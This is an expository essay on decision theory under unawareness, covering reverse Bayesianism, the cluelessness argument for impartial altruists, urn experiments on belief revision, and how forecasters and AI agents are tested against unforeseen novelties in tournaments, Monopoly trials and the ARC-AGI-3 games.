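Steele and Stefánsson suggest relying on experience to decide when to add the "??" column. People can learn that their lists of states tend to be incomplete when an action is new to them or a problem is unusually complex. An agent that doesn't suspect its list is incomplete has no reason to add the column, so none of this reasoning will affect its choice.

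In economics, *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) derives a similar theory from axioms about choices. In its example, a patient chooses between two drugs, each of which can lead to success, failure or "none of the above", such as a side effect that nobody has foreseen. Each state combines a result for one drug with a result for the other, so there are nine states. The patient can fully describe only the four in which both drugs lead to success or failure.

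Karni and Vierø want every choice in the theory to be one that someone could carry out. They therefore allow a bet that promises whatever new result people discover, if they discover one, but exclude a bet that promises an unknown result in a state where nothing unknown turns up, because nobody could deliver it. With this restriction, they proved that anyone who satisfies their axioms acts as if maximising expected utility with one extra number, the utility of the unknown, which is low for someone who fears the unknown and high for someone excited by it.

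Suppose success has a utility of 100 and failure 0. The old drug succeeds 70 per cent of the time and has no unknown effects. The new one succeeds 65 per cent of the time, fails 25 per cent of the time and does something unforeseen 10 per cent of the time. If the unforeseen result has utility *u*, the new drug's expected utility is 65 + 0.1*u*, compared with 70 for the old one. The patient should therefore choose the new drug if *u* is above 50, a condition that a model without the unforeseen result would leave out.

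One of the axioms implies that the utility of the unknown does not depend on what the act would yield in the states that the patient can fully describe. *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø, 2021) extends the approach to decisions over long periods. In both versions, the extra number describes the patient's attitude, not what that attitude should be.

### Objections to caution

A strict precautionary rule that forbids any act that might have a disastrous unlisted consequence would forbid every option, including doing nothing, because any of them might have one. For example, geoengineering might damage the climate in ways nobody has imagined, and so might letting the planet warm without it.

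Preferring the familiar option does not solve the problem, because familiar options can also have consequences that nobody listed. Steele and Stefánsson note that when Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, some people thought imported coal was a workable alternative. A cautious planner might have chosen coal because it was the most common source of energy in Europe. Climate change, a large consequence missing from the list, turned out to count against coal. The break-even test avoids this mistake only if the user considers surprises under both options.

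Unknown gains may also offset unknown losses. People go to film festivals partly to discover kinds of film they have never heard of. Suppose plan A would do 150 better than B if there is a good surprise and 150 worse if there is a bad one. B is then better only if the bad surprise is more likely than the good one by more than about 5 percentage points. This weakens the case for avoiding new things altogether. It weakens the case for trials less, because they limit losses and still let the distributor expand if the surprise is good.

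Each of these policies, including reserves, trials and equal shares, maximises expected utility under some prior. For example, a Bayesian will choose the capped plan if they give the unlisted event a probability of 10 per cent, but not if they give it 2 per cent. People can therefore use these policies without rejecting Bayesian theory. But a prior chosen afterwards to justify a policy does not help anyone choose the policy.

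Both sides do the same calculation in the break-even test. They disagree only when the distributor cannot say whether *p* is above or below 5 per cent, and the dispute is again over whether to act on a best guess.

### Unawareness and the good of everyone

The distributor can use the test because it cares about one business and can cap its losses. Impartial altruists, who give equal weight to everyone's welfare wherever and whenever they live, have neither advantage. The effects of their actions may continue for millions of years, and no contract limits the harm. DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that they therefore cannot justify preferring one action to another by their total consequences.

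DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, sets out the argument in three premises:

1. To prefer A to B on impartial grounds, a person needs reason to expect that a better reasoner, who could add up all the consequences, would give A the higher expected value.
2. If the person's understanding of the consequences is vague enough, they have no reason to expect this of either action.
3. Everyone's understanding of the total consequences of their actions is that vague.

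DiGiovanni gives each action a range of values, one for each reasonable way of filling in what is missing, and compares actions much as Bewley's rule does. Suppose the listed consequences favour A over B by 10, and the unlisted ones have a probability of 0.2. If the choice is about what to have for lunch, the unlisted consequences might favour either option by at most 1, so A's overall advantage lies between 7.8 and 8.2. If the choice is about how to improve the far future, they might favour either option by 100. A's overall advantage then lies anywhere from −12 to 28, and the person choosing has no grounds for preferring A.

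The argument depends mostly on the third premise. To support it, DiGiovanni points out that altruists have repeatedly discovered considerations that made an apparently good action look bad. Their plans also depend on things nobody has experience of, such as superintelligent machines and space settlement. Even if all three premises are true, people can have other reasons for acting, such as honesty or compassion.

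DiGiovanni rejects the reply that unknown consequences cancel out because they are as likely to be good as bad. One argument is that discovering a new consideration would make the chances unequal. A Bayesian can accept this, since an even chance of heads is a reasonable estimate before a coin lands, even though seeing the result will change it. DiGiovanni's better argument is that altruists already have some evidence about what they may be missing. Some of it suggests good consequences and some suggests bad ones, and there is no reason to think the two balance exactly. The dispute is then again about whether people should act on a best guess when they can't defend it against other guesses.

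Richard Ngo objects that everyday decisions also involve vague models and missing possibilities, yet nobody thinks people are clueless about those. DiGiovanni replies that the difference is one of degree, and that comparisons fail once they depend on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. This reply is reasonable, but it leaves many cases in between unsettled. For example, the effects of reducing malaria over the next decade are far harder to assess than the effects of choosing a lunch, but far easier to assess than effects over the next million years.

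In August 2026 the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing good effectively, held a competition for criticisms of the argument. It attracted 76 essays, according to *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026). Elliott Thornley won with an argument that resembles Raiffa's coin toss. In Raiffa's example, neither green nor yellow was certain to be a better bet than white, but tossing a coin to choose between green and yellow was. If real decisions contain options like the bet on white, an altruist can rule those options out without knowing which of the others is best. Thornley therefore recommends choosing an action that is uniquely best under at least one permitted distribution.

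One of the judges quoted in *Results* found the argument neat but thought it gave an action very little support. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best under one distribution and terrible under another, which favours leaving to campaign for a pause in AI development. Options like the bet on white are also hard to recognise in practice. Thornley suggested comparing an action with its close neighbours, such as a $5 donation with donations of $4.99 and $5.01. But if $5 is never better than both, all three may be equally good, as Thornley accepted when a reader raised the point.

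Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, proposed replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a degree of preference. One version takes the difference between the midpoints of two actions' ranges and divides it by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. If A's value lies between 0 and 100 and B's between −20 and 60, the degree is (50 − 20) ÷ (50 + 40), or about 0.33 in A's favour. This avoids suddenly switching from "A is better" to "no preference" when B does better under just one distribution. It still needs definite end points for the ranges, and one judge thought these would be hopelessly unclear in practice.

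The other runner-up, writing as "Impartial Partially", proposed counting each person's interests separately and ignoring those for whom the effect is unclear. A donation that clearly helps one person and has unclear effects on everyone else would then be worth making. A judge replied that an anti-malaria donation also seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, so the method may not settle real cases.

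The judges decided not to award a further prize of up to $50,000 because the essays had not significantly changed their minds. Their decision is weak evidence for the argument, since DiGiovanni was one of the three judges.

*Unawareness as a computational constraint* (West, 2026) treats unawareness as a shortage of thinking time. It supposes that people know the relevant facts but haven't yet worked out what follows from them. On this model, they can estimate how much they are missing and keep thinking until the chance of an important omission is small enough. The model suits a distributor who has overlooked floods better than it suits Iceland's planners in 1904, because more thought alone would not have given the planners the measurements that later showed the climate was changing.

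The practical consequences depend on which premise someone rejects. DiGiovanni suggests that people who think they may ignore the consequences they are clueless about should probably focus on near-term problems. Those who would rather act on a best guess about everything should consider even strange and remote possibilities. People who accept the argument but think it doesn't rule out some cautious steps might save their money until they understand more. This is the same policy as the distributor's cash reserve, and it carries the same risk that the best opportunity may be gone by the time they are ready to spend.

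## Revising beliefs when a new possibility appears

A cash reserve may help the distributor survive a surprise, but the distributor still has to decide what to believe afterwards. Suppose the unit next to its shop is empty, and the distributor assigns a probability of 0.6 to a butcher renting it and 0.4 to a grocer. Then someone mentions that a florist might rent it, which the distributor had not considered. The distributor now has to decide what probability to give the butcher.

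Bayesians normally revise beliefs by conditionalisation, which means applying Bayes' rule to new evidence. If the grocer rents somewhere else, the distributor removes the grocer from the list and the butcher's probability rises to 1. Conditionalisation can remove states but cannot add them, because Bayes' rule rescales existing probabilities and the florist has none. Giving the florist a prior of zero would not help, because rescaling zero still gives zero.

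Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, trace conditionalisation to the cautious principle of changing only the beliefs that new information directly affects. They ask whether the same principle can guide someone who becomes aware of a new possibility.

### Keeping the old ratios

Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed the best-known rule of this kind. When a new possibility appears, the ratios between the old probabilities stay the same. If the distributor gives the florist a probability of 0.25, the other two share the remaining 0.75 in their old proportions:

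- butcher: 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45
- grocer: 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30
- florist: 0.25

The butcher is still one and a half times as likely as the grocer. The rule is called reverse Bayesianism because conditionalisation undoes it. If the florist later drops out, the butcher's probability returns to 0.45 ÷ 0.75 = 0.6.

The distributor has a reason not to leave the old figures at 0.6 and 0.4. Someone who leaves them there will accept bets that can lose but cannot win, as Pettigrew points out in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*. With those figures, the distributor would pay $60 for a ticket worth $100 if the butcher comes and $40 for a ticket worth $100 if the grocer comes. Buying both breaks even if the butcher or the grocer comes and loses $100 if the florist does. This argument is weaker than a Dutch book argument, in which the loss is certain.

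Reverse Bayesianism does not determine the 0.25. If the distributor had assigned the florist 0.05, the other figures would be 0.57 and 0.38, which have the same ratio. Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their theory does not predict the probability of new events.

Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, add an assumption that settles part of what the rule leaves open. It matters when each state combines the results of several acts. Suppose the distributor believes that selling from vans is sure to make a profit, and that selling from a shop makes a profit with probability 0.6 and a loss with probability 0.4. Then it discovers that vans can also make a loss, and puts the chance of this at 0.25. There are now four states:

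| | Shop makes a profit | Shop makes a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Vans make a profit | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Vans make a loss | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Reverse Bayesianism gives the figures in the top row, because those states were on the old list, but it does not determine how to divide the 0.25 between the two states in the bottom row. Under act independence, the assumption that the result of one act carries no information about the result of another, the 0.25 divides in the same proportions as before. The distributor still has to get the 0.25 itself from another source.

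The assumption is often false. If vans and shops both lose money when people eat less bread, the chance that both make a loss should be higher than 0.10. In a medical example from Chakravarty and colleagues, whether someone catches HIV from sharing needles is related to whether they would catch it from unprotected sex, because both depend on how common the virus is. In such cases people also need to know how strongly the results are correlated.

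### New alternatives and divided ones

The florist is an example of expansion, in which someone adds a possibility that is incompatible with all the old ones. In refinement, someone divides an old possibility into more detailed ones. Steele and Stefánsson illustrate the difference with a filmgoer who knows that the local cinema is showing one foreign film tonight. The filmgoer considers two languages, French and German, and two genres, thriller and comedy, which gives four combinations. If the filmgoer realises that the film might be a drama, the list expands to six. If the filmgoer instead realises that the language might be easy or hard to follow, each of the four combinations is divided in two.

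Suppose the filmgoer thought German twice as likely as French. Under reverse Bayesianism, German stays twice as likely after either discovery, which seems sensible. Discovering dramas lowers the probabilities of thriller and comedy, because some probability must now go to dramas. Discovering that films vary in language difficulty leaves the old probabilities unchanged, because the probabilities of an easy and a hard French thriller add up to the original probability of a French thriller.

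If the distributor's road floods only when it rains, the flood is part of the rain state, though it is easily mistaken for a third state alongside rain and no rain. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.3 and the distributor puts the chance of a flood at 0.05. The 0.05 should come out of the 0.3, and the chance of dry weather should stay at 0.7. Treating the flood as a separate state would lower the chance of dry weather to 0.665 (0.95 × 0.7) for no reason.

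### When the new possibility favours an old one

Steele and Stefánsson argue that reverse Bayesianism is not a general requirement of rationality, because a new possibility can count in favour of one old possibility over another. In one of their examples, nineteenth-century physicists could ask whether the measured speed of light depends on how fast the observer is moving, but they had not thought of special relativity, according to which it does not. After Einstein proposed the theory and physicists accepted it, they became more confident that the measured speed is always the same. But they accepted the theory partly because of evidence, so ordinary learning could explain some of the change.

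The other example avoids this problem. Someone sees their partner, who had claimed to be working late, enter their best friend's house, and concludes that the two are having an affair rather than just being good friends. Then somebody suggests that the two may be planning a surprise birthday party. An affair now seems less likely relative to friendship than before, although nobody has observed anything new.

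Some invented numbers show why. Suppose the person's prior was 0.05 for an affair and 0.95 for friendship. They thought the chance of a secret visit was 0.5 if there was an affair but only 0.005 if there was not. After the visit, Bayes' rule gives an affair a probability of

(0.05 × 0.5) ÷ (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.005) ≈ 0.84.

A party would give friends a good reason to meet secretly. If thinking of a party raises the 0.005 to 0.1, the same calculation gives 0.21. The person had underestimated how well friendship could explain what they saw, and keeping the old ratio would preserve that mistake.

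Refinement can have the same effect. Suppose the filmgoer associates easy language with thrillers and thinks the cinema's owner is simple-minded. Once the filmgoer realizes that films differ in how hard their language is, a thriller seems more likely than before, relative to a comedy.

### The defenders' replies

A defender of the rule could say that "they are having an affair" means something different once the party is a possibility, so the person is not revising an old belief. Steele and Stefánsson find this ad hoc, since the person would say they were asking the same question throughout. This defense would also make the rule nearly empty, because a defender could explain away any counterexample in the same way.

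Defenders could also say that the filmgoer was only correcting careless reasoning, because anyone who thought the owner simple-minded should already have expected a simple film. Steele and Stefánsson answer that the filmgoer had never considered that a film's language could make it simple, and could not have drawn the conclusion without that idea. This seems right for real people, who often lack only one idea they need to reach a conclusion.

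A more promising reply divides the change into two steps: the person first makes room for the party while keeping the old ratios, and then revises the ratios by learning. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing prompts the second step. Two steps make sense when someone receives evidence along with a new idea, and *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) develops a theory of this kind. In that theory, reverse Bayesianism is the special case in which the person has nothing further to learn from the evidence. But if people may change the ratios in the second step without any evidence, reverse Bayesianism no longer limits what they end up believing.

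de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, thinks that Bayesians need no new rule, because ordinary Bayesianism can treat every discovery as a refinement. The florist, for example, would be part of a catch-all, "someone else rents the unit". This works if the distributor had already given "someone else" a sensible probability. It does not help a distributor who had divided the whole probability between the butcher and the grocer.

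Steele and Stefánsson conclude that reverse Bayesianism holds when the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison between the old ones. The surprise party example does not meet this condition, but the florist example does, because the fact that florists rent shops is no reason to expect a butcher rather than a grocer.

### Why no formula settles relevance

Two examples from Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, suggest that there is no formal test of relevance. In one, a guest is staying with Bob, a tenant who shares a flat with his landlord. The guest hears singing from the shower and gives Bob and the landlord a probability of 0.5 each of being the singer. Then it occurs to the guest that the flat may have another tenant. In the other, someone is about to see a fair coin tossed and believes that the tails side always shows a lion. Then they discover that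 some coins show Stonehenge instead.

If the new possibility gets 0.2 in each case, these are the natural revisions:

| Example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Singer | Landlord 0.5, Bob 0.5 | Landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4, other tenant 0.2 |
| Coin | Heads 0.5, lion 0.5 | Heads 0.5, lion 0.3, Stonehenge 0.2 |

The landlord and Bob stay equally likely, so the chance that the singer is a tenant rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Heads and tails also stay equally likely, so the lion becomes less likely than heads. The two lists have the same structure, so a rule based only on structure cannot give both answers. Mahtani shows that a formal test from an earlier draft by Steele and Stefánsson works for the singer example but fails for the coin example, where it allows tails to become more likely than heads.

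Mahtani's explanation is that people already have attitudes towards possibilities they have not consciously considered. A guest who knew the flat well would be astonished to meet another tenant, while a guest on a first visit to a large shared house would hardly be surprised. Asking what the old figures were based on also helps. The 0.5 for heads came from the symmetry of the coin, which a different engraving does not change, whereas the 0.5 for the landlord came from a wrong count of the people who might be singing. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, instead concludes from Mahtani's examples that theorists need an account of how the list of possibilities changes before they can state a rule for the probabilities.

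According to Pettigrew, people tend to abandon their old probabilities when they realise they would have started with different ones had they known of the new possibility. The surprise-party calculation applied this idea by returning to the prior and recalculating from there.

Pettigrew's own example is less convincing. Someone with no relevant information thinks a friend equally likely to be a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, and then learns that there are two kinds of liberal. Pettigrew thinks they may reasonably give each of the four positions a probability of 1/4, which raises the probability that the friend is a liberal from 1/3 to 1/2. But this reasoning depends on the principle of indifference. If they had learned of two kinds of conservative instead, it would have raised the probability that the friend is a conservative.

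Pettigrew also examined whether six arguments for conditionalisation support a rule for new possibilities. In this setting, some impose no limits, some impose very weak ones, and some require people to keep all their old probabilities after a refinement. The difficulty is partly that several of the arguments apply to a person's plan for responding to each piece of news, and nobody can make such a plan for something like the distributor's parcels. The strong case for conditionalisation therefore does not carry over to reverse Bayesianism. Stefánsson and Steele have since argued that rationality does place strict limits on how people can expect to respond to discoveries they anticipate.

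### Losing confidence in the old prior

Discovering a new possibility may also make people doubt all their old probabilities, which they based on an incomplete list. Schipper's *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* (2025) models this doubt with second-order beliefs, which are degrees of confidence in different priors.

Suppose the distributor is 90 per cent confident that the chance of a rival opening nearby is 1/2, and 10 per cent confident that it is 2/3. It acts on the prior it trusts most, so it uses 1/2. Then it realises that the rival might also sell coffee. Each prior can be extended in many ways, depending on how the chance of a rival is divided between one that sells coffee and one that doesn't. Suppose the distributor considers ten versions of the first prior and splits its 90 per cent equally among them, so each gets 9 per cent. It considers only one version of the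 second, which keeps the full 10 per cent. That is now the version it trusts most, so it uses 2/3. The distributor has applied reverse Bayesianism both to each prior and to its confidence in them, but to an observer its choices would appear to break the rule.

Schipper shows that even a tiny doubt about the original prior can have this effect. However, the switch happens only because the distributor picks one prior and ignores the rest. If the distributor averaged them, it would put the chance of a rival at 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 2/3, or about 0.517, both before and after thinking of coffee. Schipper accepts that picking a single prior makes the proposal less Bayesian, and suggests using it for discoveries that transform how a person sees the world. The proposal describes how such a person might change their mind better than it justifies the change.

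Replacing a refuted view does not by itself make anyone more cautious about the next one. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) describes agents who have repeatedly abandoned their beliefs after surprises but are still certain that their current beliefs include the truth. It then considers agents who suspect they are missing something. These agents find an unknown outcome attractive only when the outcomes they know about offer little.

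### Surprises from an urn

Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2022), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, tested whether people keep the ratios between their old probabilities when a new outcome appears. In their first experiment, 344 people in Germany watched 20 draws from an urn and estimated the chance of each prize. The urn held 24 balls worth 80 tokens and 36 worth 190, but participants did not know these numbers. The experimenters then showed them a ball with a new prize from another urn, poured all 15 of that urn's balls into the first, and asked for new estimates. The real chances of the old prizes fell from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.32 and 0.48, so their ratio stayed at two thirds.

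In the four treatments, the new prize was either 15 or 375 tokens, and the experimenters had either told participants that the urn held exactly two prizes or warned them that new balls might arrive. The average change in the ratio ranged from −0.039 to 0.016. A statistical test rejected the rule only in the treatment that combined the warning with the 375-token prize. In that treatment, 61 of 100 people moved the ratio in one direction and 29 in the other, though most changes were small.

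Only about a fifth of people kept the ratio exactly the same. The rest raised or lowered it, and their changes largely cancelled out in the averages, so the rule describes the group better than it describes most individuals.

On average, participants gave unseen prizes no probability before the new urn appeared. The estimates for the two known prizes added up to exactly 100 per cent for 327 of the 344 participants, including 182 of the 193 who had heard the warning. But the experimenters did not ask directly about unseen prizes, and people who had heard the warning wanted over 20 per cent more to sell their right to a draw than those who had not. Some may have been hoping for a better prize without including it in their estimates, although Becker and colleagues note that people often set high selling prices for uncertain bets.

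The second experiment measured beliefs about unseen outcomes directly. At the University of Warwick, 174 people drew marbles from four simulated urns, each containing 100 marbles in two to four colours. They drew 30 times from each urn, with each marble replaced before the next draw. After every draw, they estimated how many marbles in the urn were of each colour they had seen and how many were of colours they had not seen.

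When a new colour appeared, the ratios between participants' estimates for the old colours did not change significantly in any of nine comparisons, after a correction for multiple tests. The ratio stayed exactly the same in 43 per cent of cases. In nearly two thirds of those, the participant had left the old estimates unchanged, which was easy to do because a button on the screen let people re-enter their previous figures.

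Participants expected fewer unseen colours as they drew more marbles, but about a third still expected one after the last draw. They also had trouble judging how much probability to take from the known colours when a new one appeared, which reverse Bayesianism leaves open. When a fourth colour appeared, their estimates for it and the remaining unseen colours added up to more than twice what they had just given all unseen colours. Some increase is reasonable, because a new colour is evidence that the urn is more varied than it seemed. Becker and colleagues think most of the increase was a bias, since it was larger for colours that appeared later, when participants had less to learn.

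Urn experiments are a good way to test whether people keep the ratio between old probabilities the same when a new outcome appears. In the first experiment, participants knew that the new balls did not replace any old ones, so the new prize had no bearing on the old ratio. Even critics of reverse Bayesianism accept the rule in these conditions. The experiments therefore cannot show how people respond to cases like the surprise party, where they ought to change the ratio. A new colour also requires no new concept, because everyone already knows what a purple marble is. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that their surprises were easy to understand, and suggest testing more complex ones.

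### What to do when a new possibility appears

Someone who has thought of a new possibility can deal with it in four steps:

1. Name it in enough detail to work out what each available act would lead to, and decide whether it is a new alternative or part of an old one.
2. Ask whether it bears on the comparison between the old possibilities. It may do so if it changes how well they explain the existing evidence, or if it undermines whatever the old figures were based on.
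3. If it has no bearing on the comparison, choose a probability for it and keep the old ratios. If it does, go back to the prior, correct it and apply Bayes' rule to the evidence again.
4. Reopen the choice, including any acts that make sense only now.

It also matters who raised the possibility. A landlord who mentions that a rival bakery might rent the empty unit may want the distributor to rent it first. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) discusses this as a possible objection to using reverse Bayesianism when people have competing interests.

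People may be reluctant to reconsider a plan once they have committed to it. The online essay *Open-minded updatelessness* compares an agent that keeps to its plan whatever it discovers with one that revises its prior and switches to the plan it should have chosen at the start. The first agent is consistent over time, but its plan may ignore something important.

For the distributor, the flood is part of the rain state, so the probabilities are 0.7 for dry weather, 0.25 for rain with the road open and 0.05 for a flood. Suppose a flood would lose the distributor $14 on an order of 700 loaves, $16 on 800 and $18 on 900. The expected utilities are 19.25, 20.75 and 21.90, so 900 loaves is still the best order. But the distributor can now consider paying a farmer for the right to use a track whenever the road floods. If using the track would turn the $18 loss into the usual rainy-day profit of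 $17, the right is worth up to 0.05 × 35, or $1.75 a day.

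## Testing a forecaster or a decision rule against surprises

The bread distributor could test how well two decision rules handle surprises before the next one arrives, by applying them to a table that omits an event and then working out how each choice would turn out if that event happened. Suppose it uses the original table, which has rows only for rain and no rain, with a 0.3 chance of rain. Maximin selects 700 loaves and expected utility selects 900. If the omitted event is a flood, 700 loaves lose $14 and 900 lose $18, so maximin does better by $4. If it is a festival where every loaf sells, 700 loaves earn $21 and 900 earn $27, so expected utility does better by $6.

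Which forecaster or decision rule does best in a test depends on which surprises the tester thought of. Anyone who writes a test for unlisted events has to list some first, and will probably miss the same things as the people who rely on the rule. Testers can reduce this problem by scoring forecasts against whatever happens, by hiding new conditions from the system under test, or by letting it act in the real world.

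### Forecasts of a range

People can forecast a number without listing everything that might affect it. Suppose a bread distributor is 80 per cent sure that it will sell between 20,000 and 24,000 loaves next month. If a flood that nobody had listed closes the road, sales will fall below the range. One miss proves little, but over many forecasts about 80 per cent of such ranges should contain the result.

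Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, in *Managerial Miscalibration*, applied this test to companies' finance chiefs. Over ten years they collected more than 13,300 forecasts of stock market returns. The actual return fell inside the executives' 80 per cent ranges only 36 per cent of the time. If returns follow a bell curve and the ranges were centred correctly, they needed to be about 2.7 times as wide to reach 80 per cent. When markets were very uncertain, the executives lowered the bottom of their ranges, but not by enough, and their calibration was at its worst. Those who were overconfident about the market were also overconfident about their own firms.

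The 13,300 forecasts are not independent tests, because everyone who answered at the same time was predicting the same market. A single crash could produce hundreds of misses, and the share might have been well above 36 per cent in a calmer decade. But the error also occurs outside markets. In *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, Boutros, Ben-David, Graham and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which people gave ranges that were too narrow for quantities such as the number of eggs produced in a year.

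### Tournaments with listed answers

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments in which AI programs and professional forecasters assign probabilities to the same future events. In summer 2026, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best programs by 0.26 points per question (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94 per cent of the time. Four of the professionals still ranked above every individual program. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points. On a yes-or-no question, a 20-point lead is like giving the actual outcome a 61 per cent chance when the opponent gave it 50 per cent, and a 0.26-point lead is like giving it 50.1 per cent.

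Programs now forecast about as well as very good human forecasters on questions of this kind. The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion in July from its own benchmark, ForecastBench (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). However, the questions come with their possible answers listed. In Metaculus's spring tournament, each question asked for a yes or no, one of several options, or a number. One asked whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. A forecaster could give that a sensible probability without imagining any of the events that might delay it.

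Metaculus also excluded from the comparison any question that it had annulled or could not settle cleanly. That is reasonable for ranking forecasters, but it can remove the surprises that matter most here. Suppose a question asks which of two companies will release a product first, and the companies merge. Neither answer fits, so the tournament drops the question, and nobody loses points for failing to consider a merger.

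The questions are also mostly about the near future. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this limits what the tournaments can show. Good Judgment sells forecasts made by people, so it has an interest in the dispute, but the point is fair because a three-month question leaves less time for something unimagined to happen than a thirty-year water supply plan does.

Good average calibration can hide errors in important areas. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* summarises an analysis of about a million questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. Overall, events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but forecasts in some highly consequential areas were consistently too high or too low.

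AI may be one such area. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical questions, before the end of the year. AI proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November. A single miss at 5 per cent is weak evidence of systematic error, but a run of misses in the same direction is much stronger evidence.

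Choosing between acts also requires conditional forecasts, which estimate what would follow from each act. Alexander reports that AI programs did significantly worse on these about a year earlier. Researchers are now testing such forecasts with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which an experimenter can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens instead. Nobody can replay the bread distributor's year in this way, so a good record of predicting sales does not prove that the distributor chose the right plan.

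### Changing the rules of Monopoly

A tester can also give a system a familiar task and change something without warning. DARPA, the American military's research agency, funded many such experiments through its SAIL-ON programme, announced in 2019. The programme defined novelty as a violation of the assumptions in an agent's model of the world. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) lists the programme's eight levels of novelty: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events.

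In *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021), an agent played *Monopoly*, one of the tasks, in trials of 100 games, each against three simple programs. At some point in each trial, an independent evaluator changed the game and kept the change for the remaining games. The changes included new classes of object, altered attributes and altered representations, each at three levels of difficulty. The table gives results for games without a change and for three of the nine kinds of change.

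| Change | Novelty detected | Games won | Best rival's detection rate | Best rival's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76% | – | 64% |
| New class, hard | 48% | 29% | 24% | 43% |
| Altered attribute, medium | 90% | 94% | 90% | 69% |
| Altered representation, hard | 32% | 82% | 20% | 68% |

The agent's ability to notice changes was separate from its ability to cope with them. It missed about two thirds of the hard changes in representation but still won more often than usual, presumably because those changes did little harm to its strategy. It noticed nearly half of the hard new classes, twice the best rival's rate, but won only 29 per cent of those games, when chance alone would give about 25 per cent with four players. This supports Lehman and colleagues' point that detecting a new situation does not determine how to respond to it.

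The evaluator was separate from the teams that built the agents, so the teams could not prepare for a particular change. But they knew that *Monopoly* would change and roughly what kinds of change were possible. *NovPhy* (2023), a set of physical reasoning tests, also uses the programme's hierarchy to design its novelties. A shared hierarchy helps testers cover many kinds of surprise, but every surprise they produce belongs to a kind already listed.

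Testers also have to decide how much credit to give for caution. In a military simulation described in *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023), an agent scores 1 for completing its mission, 0.5 for correctly detecting a novelty and aborting, and 0 for failing. To get the highest average score, an agent that has detected the novelty should continue whenever its chance of success is above one half. But if success has a utility of 1, aborting 0, and failure −10 because it kills soldiers on the agent's own side, the agent should continue only when its chance of success is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. An agent could therefore score very well on the test by taking risks that its commanders would not accept.

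### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, hides much more from the system in its benchmark *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which consists of simple games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player has to work out how to win by pressing keys or selecting squares and seeing what happens.

The designers tried to make each game unlike existing video games and unlike the others in the set. They asked whether one program that solved two of the games could be at most half as long as two separate programs. If so, the games were probably too similar. They published 25 easier games and kept 110 private, and built the private ones around different mechanics.

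Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept a game only if at least two of the ten completed it the first time they saw it. So "Humans can solve 100 per cent" means that some people solved each game, not that everyone did.

The score for each completed level is

(human actions ÷ AI actions)²,

up to a cap. The human figure comes from a middle-ranking player among those who completed the level, so an agent that needs twice as many actions as that player gets 25 per cent. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, an agent that completed only the first, with three times the human number of actions, would score 1/15 × 1/9, or 0.7 per cent. In March 2026 the best of the leading models scored 0.5 per cent, so they were failing almost everything after the opening levels.

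Scores then rose quickly, partly because testers changed how they ran the models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 scored three times as high in July when it could keep its earlier reasoning between moves and compress long histories. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard setup, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9 per cent in an adapted setup that also preserves its reasoning. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent in the standard setup and 100 per cent in the adapted one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

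The adapted setup seems fairer for comparing models with people, who don't forget their reasoning after every move, while the standard setup makes it easier to compare models from different companies. With either setup, a model learned the rules and goals of unfamiliar games from experience, which the best models could hardly do eight months earlier.

### How far success in designed games carries over

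The results count against the idea that a learned system must fail when it meets rules it has never seen. *ARC-AGI-3* itself had argued in March that models could reason well only where their training covered the domain and they could check their answers exactly.

The games may no longer have been unfamiliar by November, because once a benchmark is public, developers can generate thousands of similar games and train on them. *ARC-AGI-3* gives evidence that something like this happened with the earlier ARC puzzles, which represent colours by numbers. Gemini 3 used the right colour for each number, although its instructions had not explained the code. The private games make this harder but cannot rule it out, since they share the grid, controls and general style of the public ones.

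Special preparation did not always transfer in the designers' own trials. They hired researchers to build support software for the models using three public games. With one of these systems, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but stayed at 0 on another. This is less of a concern for the adapted setup that GPT-6 Astra used, which keeps earlier reasoning and compresses a long history, because both are useful for almost any task.

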